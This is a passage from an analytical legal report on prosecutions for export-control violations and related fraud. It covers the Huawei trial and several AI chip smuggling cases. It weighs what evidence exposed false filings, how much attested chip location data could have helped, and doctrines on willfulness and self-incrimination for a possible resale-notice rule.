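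The fraud charges grew out of news reports. In 2012 and 2013, Reuters described close ties between Huawei and Skycom, a firm in Iran that had offered to sell at least €1.3 million worth of embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Huawei's banks began asking questions, and its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met an HSBC banker in 2013 to reassure him. Law360's *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz* reports that a former HSBC executive told the jury he had believed the Iranian business was aboveboard because of her assurances. Two senior bankers also testified that HSBC and Standard Chartered had kept Huawei as a client after it denied the news reports, according to MLex's *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*.

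The bankers could tell the jury what Huawei had said and why it mattered to them, but prosecutors needed other witnesses and documents to show that it was false. An engineer born in Tehran testified that Skycom had employed him on paper while he really worked for Huawei on projects for the Iranian government (Law360, *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*). The jury also heard an account of the facts that Meng had signed as part of a deal with prosecutors, who later dropped the charges against her. Meng did not testify, so a former FBI agent read her admissions aloud in October (MLex, *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*).

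Huawei argued that it had not deceived the banks. Its lawyers told jurors that the banks knew about its Iranian business and were competing to have Huawei as a customer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China's Huawei convicted in US trial over concealing Iran business from banks*. They supported this with what Law360's *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears* called a trove of documents. The jury still convicted Huawei of bank fraud, but the verdict does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors.

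The trial is better evidence than the settlements that prosecutors can prove a business lie to a jury, but it does not show that doing so is easy. Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses over more than two months, eight years after the case began. Many of them may have had little to do with Iran, since the trial also covered two decades of alleged trade-secret theft. But prosecutors also had a signed admission from Meng, a senior executive, which a chip prosecutor could not count on. The United States got it after Canada had detained her on a US warrant and she had fought extradition for nearly three years.

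In the older case of Werner Bruchhausen, prosecutors also proved the lies at trial, including the false export declarations. They lost on appeal because the court held that those lies were not wire fraud. After *Kousisis*, a prosecutor with the same evidence would have a better chance.

### Where the proof came from

These cases only modestly support the idea that a lie on a form is easy to prosecute. BIS does charge people, such as Manoj Bhayana, over false shipping declarations, but false export forms were not the main charge in any of the larger recent cases. Prosecutors treated Huawei's lies as fraud on its banks and used Cadence's false customer name to show knowledge. ZTE was penalized for lying to the government. Its 2017 guilty plea covered a false statement to investigators, along with export and obstruction charges. BIS later imposed a ban on ZTE mainly because of false statements,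 which it could do without proving intent.

In each case investigators also needed evidence from outside the statement to show that it was false. ZTE's payroll details contradicted its letters, and the Cadence work orders showed that equipment was on the university's campus. At the Huawei trial, an insider described who had really employed him. A company can destroy its records, as ZTE tried to do, and a witness faces cross-examination. *FutureWei Spins Past* (Lee, 2026) reports that Huawei's lawyers accused one early prosecution witness of lying on a form himself. An email or expense report written for ordinary business is harder to attack, because its author wasn't writing with a lawsuit in mind.

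Attested location data, if it had existed, would have helped expose only some of these lies. It would have done little to reveal Cadence's false customer name, because a timing check can only place a device within a region, and the invented address and the real campus were both in Changsha. Even a precise location would have identified the site but not the customer behind the name. At Huawei's trial, a reading from a server in Tehran would have shown that the machine was in Iran, but not that Huawei controlled Skycom.

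ZTE's claim that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012 was easier to test with location data, but a server that responded from Iran in 2014 might have arrived in 2011. To prove the claim false, investigators would have needed to show that ZTE shipped that server after March 2012, perhaps by matching its serial number to a manufacturing date or an invoice.

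## What evidence have the AI chip cases rested on?

False paperwork appears throughout the US prosecutions over smuggled AI chips, and it has mainly helped prosecutors show what the defendants knew. To prove the papers were false, investigators opened boxes, read group chats, obtained surveillance footage and found insiders who would talk. Nobody has reported location data from a chip in any of the cases. Alan Hao Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty in Houston, as has Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun in New York. The claims below about the other defendants are prosecutors' allegations.

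### The Houston case: false customers and "adapters"

Hsu ran a Texas shell company called Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

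Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that drew on his plea agreement. His first lie was to Lenovo's US compliance staff, whom he told in October 2024 that 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips) were for a US customer. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the $10.8 million order in North Carolina, took it to New York, and flew it to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

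For a second order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but the payments pointed to someone else. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired him $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025.

Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and "unlawful export activities", which probably means giving false export information under section 305. If so, his is the clearest AI chip case in which a false transfer filing led directly to a conviction. The court set his sentencing for February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

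After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu turned to a group of warehouses around New York. In May 2025, agents searched the Automated Export System for filings by a shipping company that handled the warehouses' goods. They found that since March the company had been declaring "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. In every entry, the company claimed that no licence was required and left the classification number blank. BIS agent Fox, whose affidavit supports the complaint against Benlin Yuan, wrote that smugglers leave that field blank to hide what they are sending.

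The declarations for the Canadian shipments named a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could not find a valid bank account or any business activity for the company. A bill of lading from the week the filings began showed three pallets of "adapter groups" going to the Hong Kong logistics company. Fox believed the pallets held Nvidia chips because the description matched other shipments in the scheme. A defence lawyer could call this a guess, since no agent had opened the pallets.

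### The undercover agent and the ransom

Agents investigating a New Jersey warehouse had better proof of what the boxes contained. On 10 May 2025 they learned that pallets of Nvidia chips at the warehouse were bound for China. Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour in the building and watched two men cover Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. When he asked one of them in Mandarin why they were changing the labels, the man said it was for "export purposes" and added that they probably shouldn't discuss the problems with exporting.

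When agents returned the next day, the boxes carried new labels that read "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan". The agents took away goods worth more than $30 million. They had found almost no paperwork in the warehouse, apart from two bills of lading and an invoice for 100 H200 chips that named an Australian buyer.

The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. One of them offered him $1 million for its return and asked him to invent an invoice to explain the payment, but wanted the shipment inspected first. Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing, allegedly supplied six inspectors, including at least four of his own employees.

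On 27 May, undercover agents watched the inspectors open each box and check the contents. The inspectors carried photographs of Nvidia labels and of Nvidia baseboards with SANDKYAN stickers. The inspection is strong evidence that whoever prepared the instructions knew the "adapters" were Nvidia products. After the inspection, someone wired the $1 million to a bank account the government had set up. Agents detained the goods again the next morning, when three lorries came to collect them.

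### The messages and the cooperating witness

Group chats provide most of the evidence of what Yuan knew. Before the inspection, an alleged conspirator asked him to make sure the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention "[our] end in China". Yuan replied "Alright". When BIS detained the goods, another member of a group chat told the others to dissolve it and delete everyone.

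The alleged conspirators then discussed what to tell BIS. One suggested describing the end user as "USA" and the purpose as backup for large computer simulations. A planning document called a second Colorado company, which they were considering naming as a seller, "actually a shell company" that could not withstand close scrutiny by BIS, and proposed building it a simple website. Yuan objected that some dates would be wrong if his company claimed to be the customer, and asked whether the manipulation wouldn't be "quite obvious".

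Some of the messages also help Yuan's defence. On the day of the second detention, Yuan asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and wrote that any response should be "based on the facts". The complaint does not describe his company sending the invented story to BIS, so the drafts are evidence of what the group intended. A signed filing containing the story could have been a separate offence.

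One of Yuan's employees was also helping the investigators. Agents had approached the employee, who was seeking permanent residency. According to Fox, the employee was not cooperating in exchange for money or leniency. On 28 May the employee reported that a separate batch of Nvidia chips was in the company's office, and sent photographs. One of the alleged conspirators wanted the employee to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. The employee removed the original labels and gave them to agents, but did not attach the false ones.

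Fox presented the missing labels as evidence against Yuan, who had supposedly rejected them because they would look suspicious. But the witness gave agents that explanation as an interpretation of a message from someone else, who said that Yuan did not want the labelling done and feared problems. At trial, the defence could suggest that Yuan rejected the labels because they were false.

Agents tracked the batch to another New Jersey warehouse, although Fox did not explain how. The batch now had labels for "contactor controllers" and a packing slip for a German company. An alleged conspirator had used his own passport to register that company at the German consulate in China. Within days of agents visiting the warehouse, new papers described the goods as "PCIE modules" for a company in Taipei. On 10 June agents opened the 26 boxes and found 85 Nvidia A100 chips. The changing papers gave prosecutors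 evidence that the chips were being concealed.

The case against Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling, depends more on one worker's account. In the complaint, BIS agent Christopher O'Neill described interviews with the man who had told the undercover agent about "export purposes". The worker said Gong had sent him on four or five relabelling jobs, paid him by cash or cheque and lent him a vehicle. He had seen videos about export restrictions and suspected the work was "not a good thing", but said Gong had never told him its purpose.

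The worker's account connects Gong to the labels more clearly than it shows what Gong knew about the law. Agents had arrested the worker for entering the country illegally, so the defence could argue that he had reasons to please them. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA. Both have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

### The dispute over White House records

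The trial of Yuan and Gong was due to start on 15 June 2026, but a dispute over presidential records complicated it. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to vetted customers in China. One defendant's lawyers argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client innocent.

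In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to look for any presidential policy, published or unpublished, that affected the laws in the case. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together represent the branch of government that prosecutes people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He had already indicated that refusing to hand over the records would justify dismissing the case.

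The department asked him to reconsider because the communications were privileged. Prosecutors maintained that the exports were still unlicensed at the time of the alleged scheme, regardless of what the president decided later. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the department, suggested that a Commerce Department licensing officer could explain this to the jury.

Hoyt withdrew his demand for White House records on 15 June in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He decided that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without those records. His chambers had not set a new trial date.

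Private White House discussions probably would not show what Yuan or Gong believed in 2025. The policy change may still help them at trial, because jurors might wonder how dangerous it was to export a chip that the president later approved for sale. More accurate filings or location records would not solve that problem for prosecutors.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men over a much larger alleged scheme. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

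Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025 alone.

Liaw, Chang and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false end-user records stating that the buyer would use the servers itself, so that Super Micro would approve the orders. Two of the people accused of deceiving the company held senior positions there, which could have complicated a wire fraud charge. Prosecutors instead charged all three men with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

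The buyer also had to show auditors the servers it had bought, which prosecutors say were already in China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to the indictment as recounted in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say those servers were dummies.

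The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the dummies back into Super Micro boxes. Sun allegedly also answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

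The recording shows people preparing to deceive a government inspector, so it directly supports the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It does not show where the real servers were. Prosecutors also have encrypted messages in which the defendants, brokers and the buyer's executives allegedly discussed quantities, delivery locations in China and how to hide the scheme.

Location checks on the chips might have made the deception harder, because a dummy server cannot sign a reply to a landmark server. A real server in storage would not reply either, because it would be switched off, so a missing reply would not have proved that the servers were fakes. But it would have given inspectors a reason to open the boxes and turn on some of the machines.

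Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The counts were the three original conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027.

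Sun could be an important witness against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department identified only Sun and the other broker in the images it released, so prosecutors need other evidence of Liaw's role. Sun may be able to tell a jury who gave him instructions and what the messages meant. Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun hopes for a shorter sentence.

It is unclear when Liaw's trial will begin. Patel wrote in October that the court had moved it from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, but did not say that the trial would start then. The May date may reflect another postponement, or it may be for a separate hearing.

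Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Other US cases

The table summarises four more prosecutions at their last reported stage. The Tampa details come from the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), and the Georgia details from its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The value of the payments in Greg Lui's case comes from Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026).

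| Case | Alleged false document or claim | Evidence against it | Charges | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Fake contracts and false destinations | The "realtor" handled no property deals and received money from China | ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering | Four people arrested, November 2025 |
| English, Zheng and Kelly, Georgia | Signed certificates for supposed Thai buyers | Group chats; the chipmaker could not verify the end user | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | One arrest and two surrenders, March 2026 |
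| ALX Solutions, California | Shipments addressed to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China; messages on seized phones | ECRA violation | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Lui, California | Papers giving Malaysia or Singapore as the destination | About $176 million in wire payments; other evidence not yet reported | Conspiracy to violate ECRA and two other counts | Arrested, 1 October 2026 |

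The Janford defendants allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two further shipments. The money from China and the fake contracts make it more suspicious that the company's name suggests a property firm, but the name alone would not prove a crime, since a property firm can buy computers.

The Georgia case concerns only documents, messages and attempted purchases, because neither order went through. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a Thai company, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order. The chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user but failed. In April 2024 English tried to order 500 more servers for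 a second Thai company and signed another certificate.

Prosecutors say text messages, which the Justice Department has since published, show the real plan. When Matthew Kelly wanted to provide more details about English's company, English allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Kelly later drafted a message to find partners for sales to China. Stanley Yi Zheng told him in capital letters not to mention China, because it would attract the US government's attention. Zheng also assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

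No location system could have caught this group, because it never received a chip. This is the best example among the AI chip cases of why transfer filings are useful, because the signed certificates gave prosecutors a specific promise to compare with the text messages. But English signed the certificates for a supplier, and prosecutors charged a conspiracy to export rather than the false certificates. Without the text messages, English could more easily have claimed that he believed his Thai customers were genuine.

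According to EconoTimes, Lui's papers appeared valid when the servers left the United States, because exports to the stated destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then require a licence. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that he planned to send the servers on to China. Under the November 2026 rule, shipping them to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence would usually be a violation in itself.

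EconoTimes also says a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five US prosecutions it reviewed, but it does not name the case or give the judge's reasons. Its account therefore does not show whether judges will be stricter with documents, messages or machine records.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Foreign prosecutors can charge people with local fraud or document offences even if their country does not enforce US export law. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that the men had misled server suppliers about who would receive or use the equipment. As with wire fraud in the United States, the case centres on the alleged lie to the suppliers.

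Taiwan's largest chip smuggling case involves people from Nvidia and Super Micro. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China and that the authorities stopped the other 56 in Taiwan. *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) reports that 50 of the 74 travelled through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

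The defendants allegedly set up shell companies, built false websites and forged export documents. An Nvidia manager is accused of approving the shipments, although the company's rules require staff to visit the site when a customer buys more than eight advanced servers. Investigators compared chats recovered from the phones of six detained suspects with documents, according to *輝達內鬼現形！羈押7被告還原共犯結構 從上游到下游都有中共內鬼*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. As in Houston, private messages helped investigators interpret the official papers.

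何 reports that exporting such servers from Taiwan to China is not directly illegal under Taiwanese law, and that four of the defendants face up to five years in prison. The forged documents are therefore a likely basis for the charges. But five years is the maximum sentence both for forging a private document and for some unlicensed exports of strategic goods, so it doesn't show which offense was charged. If the charges are for forgery, Taiwan's prosecutors will have to prove who made the papers and that they were false, but not that the defendants understood American export rules.

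### How investigators knew where the chips were

In the US cases, prosecutors have usually used false papers as evidence of a plan to export chips illegally. Except in Hsu's plea, they have mostly charged the export or the plan, even when they had a signed certificate or a false shipping declaration. This may be because those charges carry longer sentences than a section 305 charge, and because many of the lies were told to suppliers rather than to the government.

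Investigators located the chips by ordinary means. In the Houston case, agents saw many of the chips in New Jersey, and shipping records showed that others had gone to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case have messages about delivery locations in China. Fox wrote that agents "tracked" the 85 chips from Virginia to New Jersey, by which he may have meant surveillance, carrier records or a tracking device. Nothing in his account suggests that the chips transmitted their own location, and they were boxed and without power at the time.

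For the same reason, attested location data would have helped little with the other goods that agents seized in the Houston case. It could have helped more with the servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case, if their new owners had connected them to the internet and let them reply. Prosecutors could then have compared the chips' replies with the messages about deliveries. Without those replies, proving that the servers arrived may depend heavily on the messages, shipping records and the testimony of a man who has admitted to helping deceive inspectors.

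## When does a false filing fail to bring a conviction?

A false filing looks easy to prosecute because the lie is already in writing. But the argument that it leads to a conviction has six premises, and any of them can fail:

1. The law required a filing.
2. The defendant made it, or caused someone else to make it.
3. It was false when the defendant made it.
4. The false part was material.
5. The defendant knew it was false and, for some charges, also knew that the conduct was unlawful.
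6. A US court can bring the defendant to trial.

The law favors prosecutors slightly more than this list suggests. A lie on a voluntary form is still a lie to the government, so whether the law required a filing matters mainly when a smuggler files nothing.

Not reporting a resale abroad is often legal, because most such resales require no notice. Smugglers also don't have to turn themselves in. Under BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the export regulations, anyone who learns of a violation "may" notify the agency but is explicitly not required to. A company that finds a serious violation of its own and deliberately doesn't disclose it risks a larger civil penalty for that violation, but the nondisclosure is not a separate violation.

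### Forwarders and shell companies

Exporters often have a freight forwarder file the shipment declaration. The Code of Federal Regulations requires these exporters to give the forwarder accurate information, authorise it in writing and keep documents that support the details. These records help prosecutors by linking the exporter to the declaration. But a forwarder that enters "Johor" because the exporter gave that location has not knowingly filed anything false. A warehouse operator can be in the same position. Under a final rule in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that acts as the exporter is responsible for the declaration based on information it has or has received from others.

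A client can be guilty even when a forwarder submitted the false filing, because the Census Bureau's penalty rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018), covers people who submit false information "directly or indirectly". But prosecutors then have to trace the false information to someone who knew it was false. The forwarder may have copied the address from a sales clerk, who copied it from a Hong Kong buyer's purchase order, and everyone except the buyer may have believed it.

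A shell company makes it harder to trace a false filing to the person responsible. The company named on the filing may have a rented desk and a director who signs documents without checking them. It can be convicted, but it can't go to prison and may have no money for a fine. To convict the person behind it, prosecutors need evidence that the person controlled it, such as bank records, the phone that sent the instructions or a director willing to testify. In the Houston case, the declarations named an untraceable Colorado exporter, which suggested a scheme but didn't identify the person running it.

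### True statements that a resale overtakes

Suppose a Texas exporter declares in January that 64 servers are going to a data centre in Johor. They arrive, and in April the data centre sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. The declaration was true unless someone had already planned the resale when the exporter filed it.

Prosecutors can try to prove that plan from what happened around the time of the filing. A deposit from Shenzhen that arrived before the servers left Texas would be strong evidence, as would an early booking for the onward flight. It would also help if the data centre never had enough electricity to run the machines. The resale alone is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker the longer after the filing the resale happened. An honest owner might also sell after losing customers, running short of cash or seeing chip prices rise.

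Even if a plan existed in January, the buyer may have been the only one who knew about it, in which case the exporter did not know that its declaration gave the wrong final destination.

Exporters have a duty to correct their declarations, but it may not cover this sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmitting and correcting Electronic Export Information* requires exporters to file information that is accurate "as known at the time of filing" and to report any changes as soon as they are known. A prosecutor could call the April sale a change. The exporter could reply that the declaration described a shipment to Johor, which took place as declared. BIS's broader rule on continuing statements might cover the sale, but only if the exporter learned of it.

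Prosecutors have less trouble with materiality, but where it is an element of the offence, they must still prove it to the jury under the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *Gaudin*. BIS lists "immaterial" errors in shipment declarations among its examples of minor violations. If servers declared for one country went to another, and neither destination required a licence, jurors might wonder why the mistake mattered. Prosecutors could avoid the argument by charging the exporter under section 305, which punishes false export information without using the word "material".

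### The riflescope case

Evidence that someone hid a shipment does not always prove that they knew it needed a licence. Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried in 2007 to buy 100 American riflescopes and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He lied to business associates about how many he wanted and where they were going. He was willing to pay $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700. His emails and notes showed that he thought military exports to Indonesia were illegal. A jury convicted him of trying to export defence articles without a licence, and he received a four-year sentence.

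In *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. The arms export law punishes only "willful" violations, and the government had conceded that this meant Pulungan had to know that the scopes required a licence. His secrecy showed that he thought he was violating an embargo, which the United States had actually lifted in 2005, but it didn't show that he knew about the licence requirement.

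Prosecutors also relied on web pages that the defendant had printed from a retailer, one of which said in bold red type that the scope could not be exported. The trial judge's opinion, the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Polungan* (2008), attributed a similar statement to the manufacturer and described his plan as a "clandestine shipment". The appeals judges found the retailer's notice less persuasive because it didn't explain the restriction, which might have come from the retailer's contract with the manufacturer. They also pointed out that Amazon had a similar notice on a page selling chocolate.

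The decision is narrower than it looks. The judges did not decide whether the government was right to concede the meaning of "willfully". They cited *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for dealing in guns without a licence. It was enough that the dealer knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know about the licence rule. Pulungan might have lost under that standard. The judges also said that without the recent embargo, "hugger-mugger alone might permit a jury to infer" that he knew about the licence requirement.

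In a similar dispute, a defendant named Bernardino had helped to export firearms and ammunition without a licence. He asked for a jury instruction requiring proof that he knew the goods were of a kind that needed one, but the Fifth Circuit (2011) affirmed his conviction. Prosecutors had charged him under the smuggling statute, which applies to goods that a person knows are intended for export "contrary to any law or regulation". The opinion is not binding precedent and concerns a different offence, so it does not directly contradict *Pulungan*. However, it suggests that a smuggling charge is safer for prosecutors when the defendant knew an export was illegal but may not have known why.

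A chip smuggler would find Pulungan's defence harder to use, because the performance limits for AI chips are published and the restrictions on sales to China are widely reported. Pulungan's scopes were controlled because of an official decision that the public had not seen and that the government's witness would not explain in court. Still, a reseller might hide a Chinese customer because the supplier's contract forbids resale, or because the customer wants to avoid import tax. If jurors thought either explanation might be true, hiding the customer would be weak evidence of willfulness. Messages that mention BIS or a licence would be much better evidence.

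Pulungan lied to business associates, so his lies were not false filings. If he had filed a declaration naming Saudi Arabia as the final destination, prosecutors could have charged him under section 305 without proving that he knew riflescopes needed a licence. In that respect, the false filing would have been easier to prosecute than the export. The advantage disappears if prosecutors want the 20-year maximum under ECRA, because its false-statement offence also requires willfulness.

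### Filers whom a court cannot reach

A false filing is of little use in a criminal case if the person who signed it stays abroad, because an individual's trial in a US federal court can't begin without the defendant. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and its treaties with other countries usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court.

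A false end-user statement may be easier to prosecute across borders than an export offence, because it may give a foreign prosecutor a local crime to charge, as in Singapore, or help to meet the terms of an extradition treaty.

Without an arrest, BIS can still ban a foreign company from receiving American goods, and the government can seize diverted chips within its reach. But a ban like the one that threatened ZTE, a manufacturer, would do less harm to a reseller that can close and reopen under another name. Attested location data would not solve this problem either, because the government could know where a chip is and still be unable to bring its seller to court.

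### Can the law make a smuggler report the sale?

If few resales have to be reported, Congress could require a notice for every resale. But a smuggler who filled in the notice honestly would be confessing to a crime, and under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case.

Two U.S. Supreme Court cases decided on the same day, one about gambling and one about guns, show that a prosecution can fail when the required filing would have incriminated the defendant. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the defendant had not registered as a bookmaker or paid a $50 annual tax. The form required his addresses and the names of his employees, and tax offices had to give prosecutors lists of those who paid. Betting was a crime almost everywhere, so a bookmaker who registered gave prosecutors evidence against himself. The Court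 held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence to the charges of not registering and not paying.

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a man who had an unregistered firearm. The registration rule mostly exempted people who had acquired such weapons lawfully, so it applied mainly to those who had already broken the law. The Court left both registration systems in place but held that the government could not punish people for failing to comply if they properly claimed the privilege.

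Congress then rewrote the gun law to require the person transferring a weapon to apply and wait for approval before handing it over. The recipient could not register it at all, and the government could not use the application as evidence of the applicant's earlier or simultaneous crimes. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new law and refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to crimes a person might commit later.

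A chip transfer notice would be safest if it followed the same pattern, with every seller filing before every sale. A rule that required a report only after an illegal sale would be much closer to the one in *Haynes*. Congress could also copy the ban on using the filing as evidence, but it would need an exception for false notices so that prosecutors could still use them. The privilege, which lets a person refuse to answer, does not protect false answers.

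The required-records doctrine is another defence of such a notice. It comes from *Shapiro*, a 1948 case about a fruit wholesaler who had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. *Marchetti* identified three elements: the records are of a kind the business customarily keeps, they have "public aspects", and the rules are essentially regulatory rather than aimed at suspected criminals. The doctrine can apply whether the business keeps the records for inspection or files them with the government.

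Chip sellers keep invoices and commonly record serial numbers, so a notice based on those records would probably meet the first condition. The government could argue that sales of export-controlled goods have public aspects. The last condition would be the most disputed because export controls carry heavy criminal penalties. However, most people who sell AI servers run lawful businesses. A question that went beyond ordinary records, such as "Have you sold any chips illegally?", would be much harder to defend.

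The closest precedent involves hidden guns. Virgilio Flores bought 22 revolvers, packed them in trunks with false bottoms and checked them in for a flight to Ecuador. He was convicted of failing to give the airline written notice. In *United States of America v. Virgilio Patricio Flores* (1985), eight of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges upheld the conviction because the notice rule applied to anyone shipping a gun to an unlicensed person, which was often legal, and mainly served to help carriers follow the law.

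The majority added that nobody had forced Flores to ship the guns. That argument is less convincing because *Marchetti* had rejected a similar claim that a gambler could avoid registering by giving up gambling. The majority said *Marchetti* was different because of the purpose of the law in that case and the people it targeted.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Shakir Wadi Alkhafaji* (1985) upheld the same gun law, partly because the notice went to the carrier, which could refuse the shipment without telling the government. A chip notice would share that feature if it went to Nvidia or Dell, but not if it went directly to BIS. Courts have upheld some requirements to report directly to the government, including customs declarations of cash, so a required notice to BIS could survive. It would be harder to defend if the agency used the notices mainly to find people to prosecute.

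Most chip sellers could not object on grounds of self-incrimination, because companies have no privilege against it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to a company's sole shareholder in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). He had to hand over the company's records even if they incriminated him, although prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had personally produced them. A Justice Department brief (2019) quotes a trial court that applied the rule to limited liability companies. An unincorporated trader can still claim the privilege over the act of handing over business records.

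*Braswell* concerned existing papers, but a transfer notice is a new statement. If only the smuggler who owns the company can write it, he could argue that the government is compelling his own testimony. A court might respond that the company must file and can appoint someone else to do it. Appointing someone else could satisfy the company's duty, but it does not settle whether prosecutors could punish the owner personally for refusing to write the notice.

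### When filing nothing is the crime

The usual reply to these difficulties is that prosecutors can charge the defendant with failing to file a required form. This approach worked against Alkhafaji, who checked in luggage containing three shotguns and eight handguns for a flight from Detroit to Baghdad in 1982. The jury acquitted him of trying to export the guns illegally but convicted him of failing to notify the airline. The trial judge set the conviction aside, but the Sixth Circuit restored it.

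Chip exporters already face a similar charge under section 305, which punishes anyone who "knowingly fails to file" export information. The U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* also sets a civil penalty of $1,000 a day for a late or missing declaration, up to $10,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. BIS can separately penalise a company for breaking a reporting requirement in the export regulations, though a criminal charge under ECRA would again require willfulness.

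To convict someone under section 305 for not filing, prosecutors must prove that the shipment required a declaration, that the defendant was responsible for filing it, and that none was filed. A search of the government's filing system should settle the last point. But the declaration is due before the goods leave, so if agents seize servers in a New Jersey warehouse a week before the flight, the exporter can say that it still had time to file.

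The scope of "knowingly" is less clear. It could mean only that the exporter knew there was no declaration, or also that the exporter knew one was required. In the Flores case, the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove Flores knew about the duty to notify the airline. But "knowingly" describes the delivery of the package in the gun law, while it comes directly before "fails to file" in the export law. A chip exporter therefore has a better argument than Flores had that prosecutors must prove knowledge of the duty.

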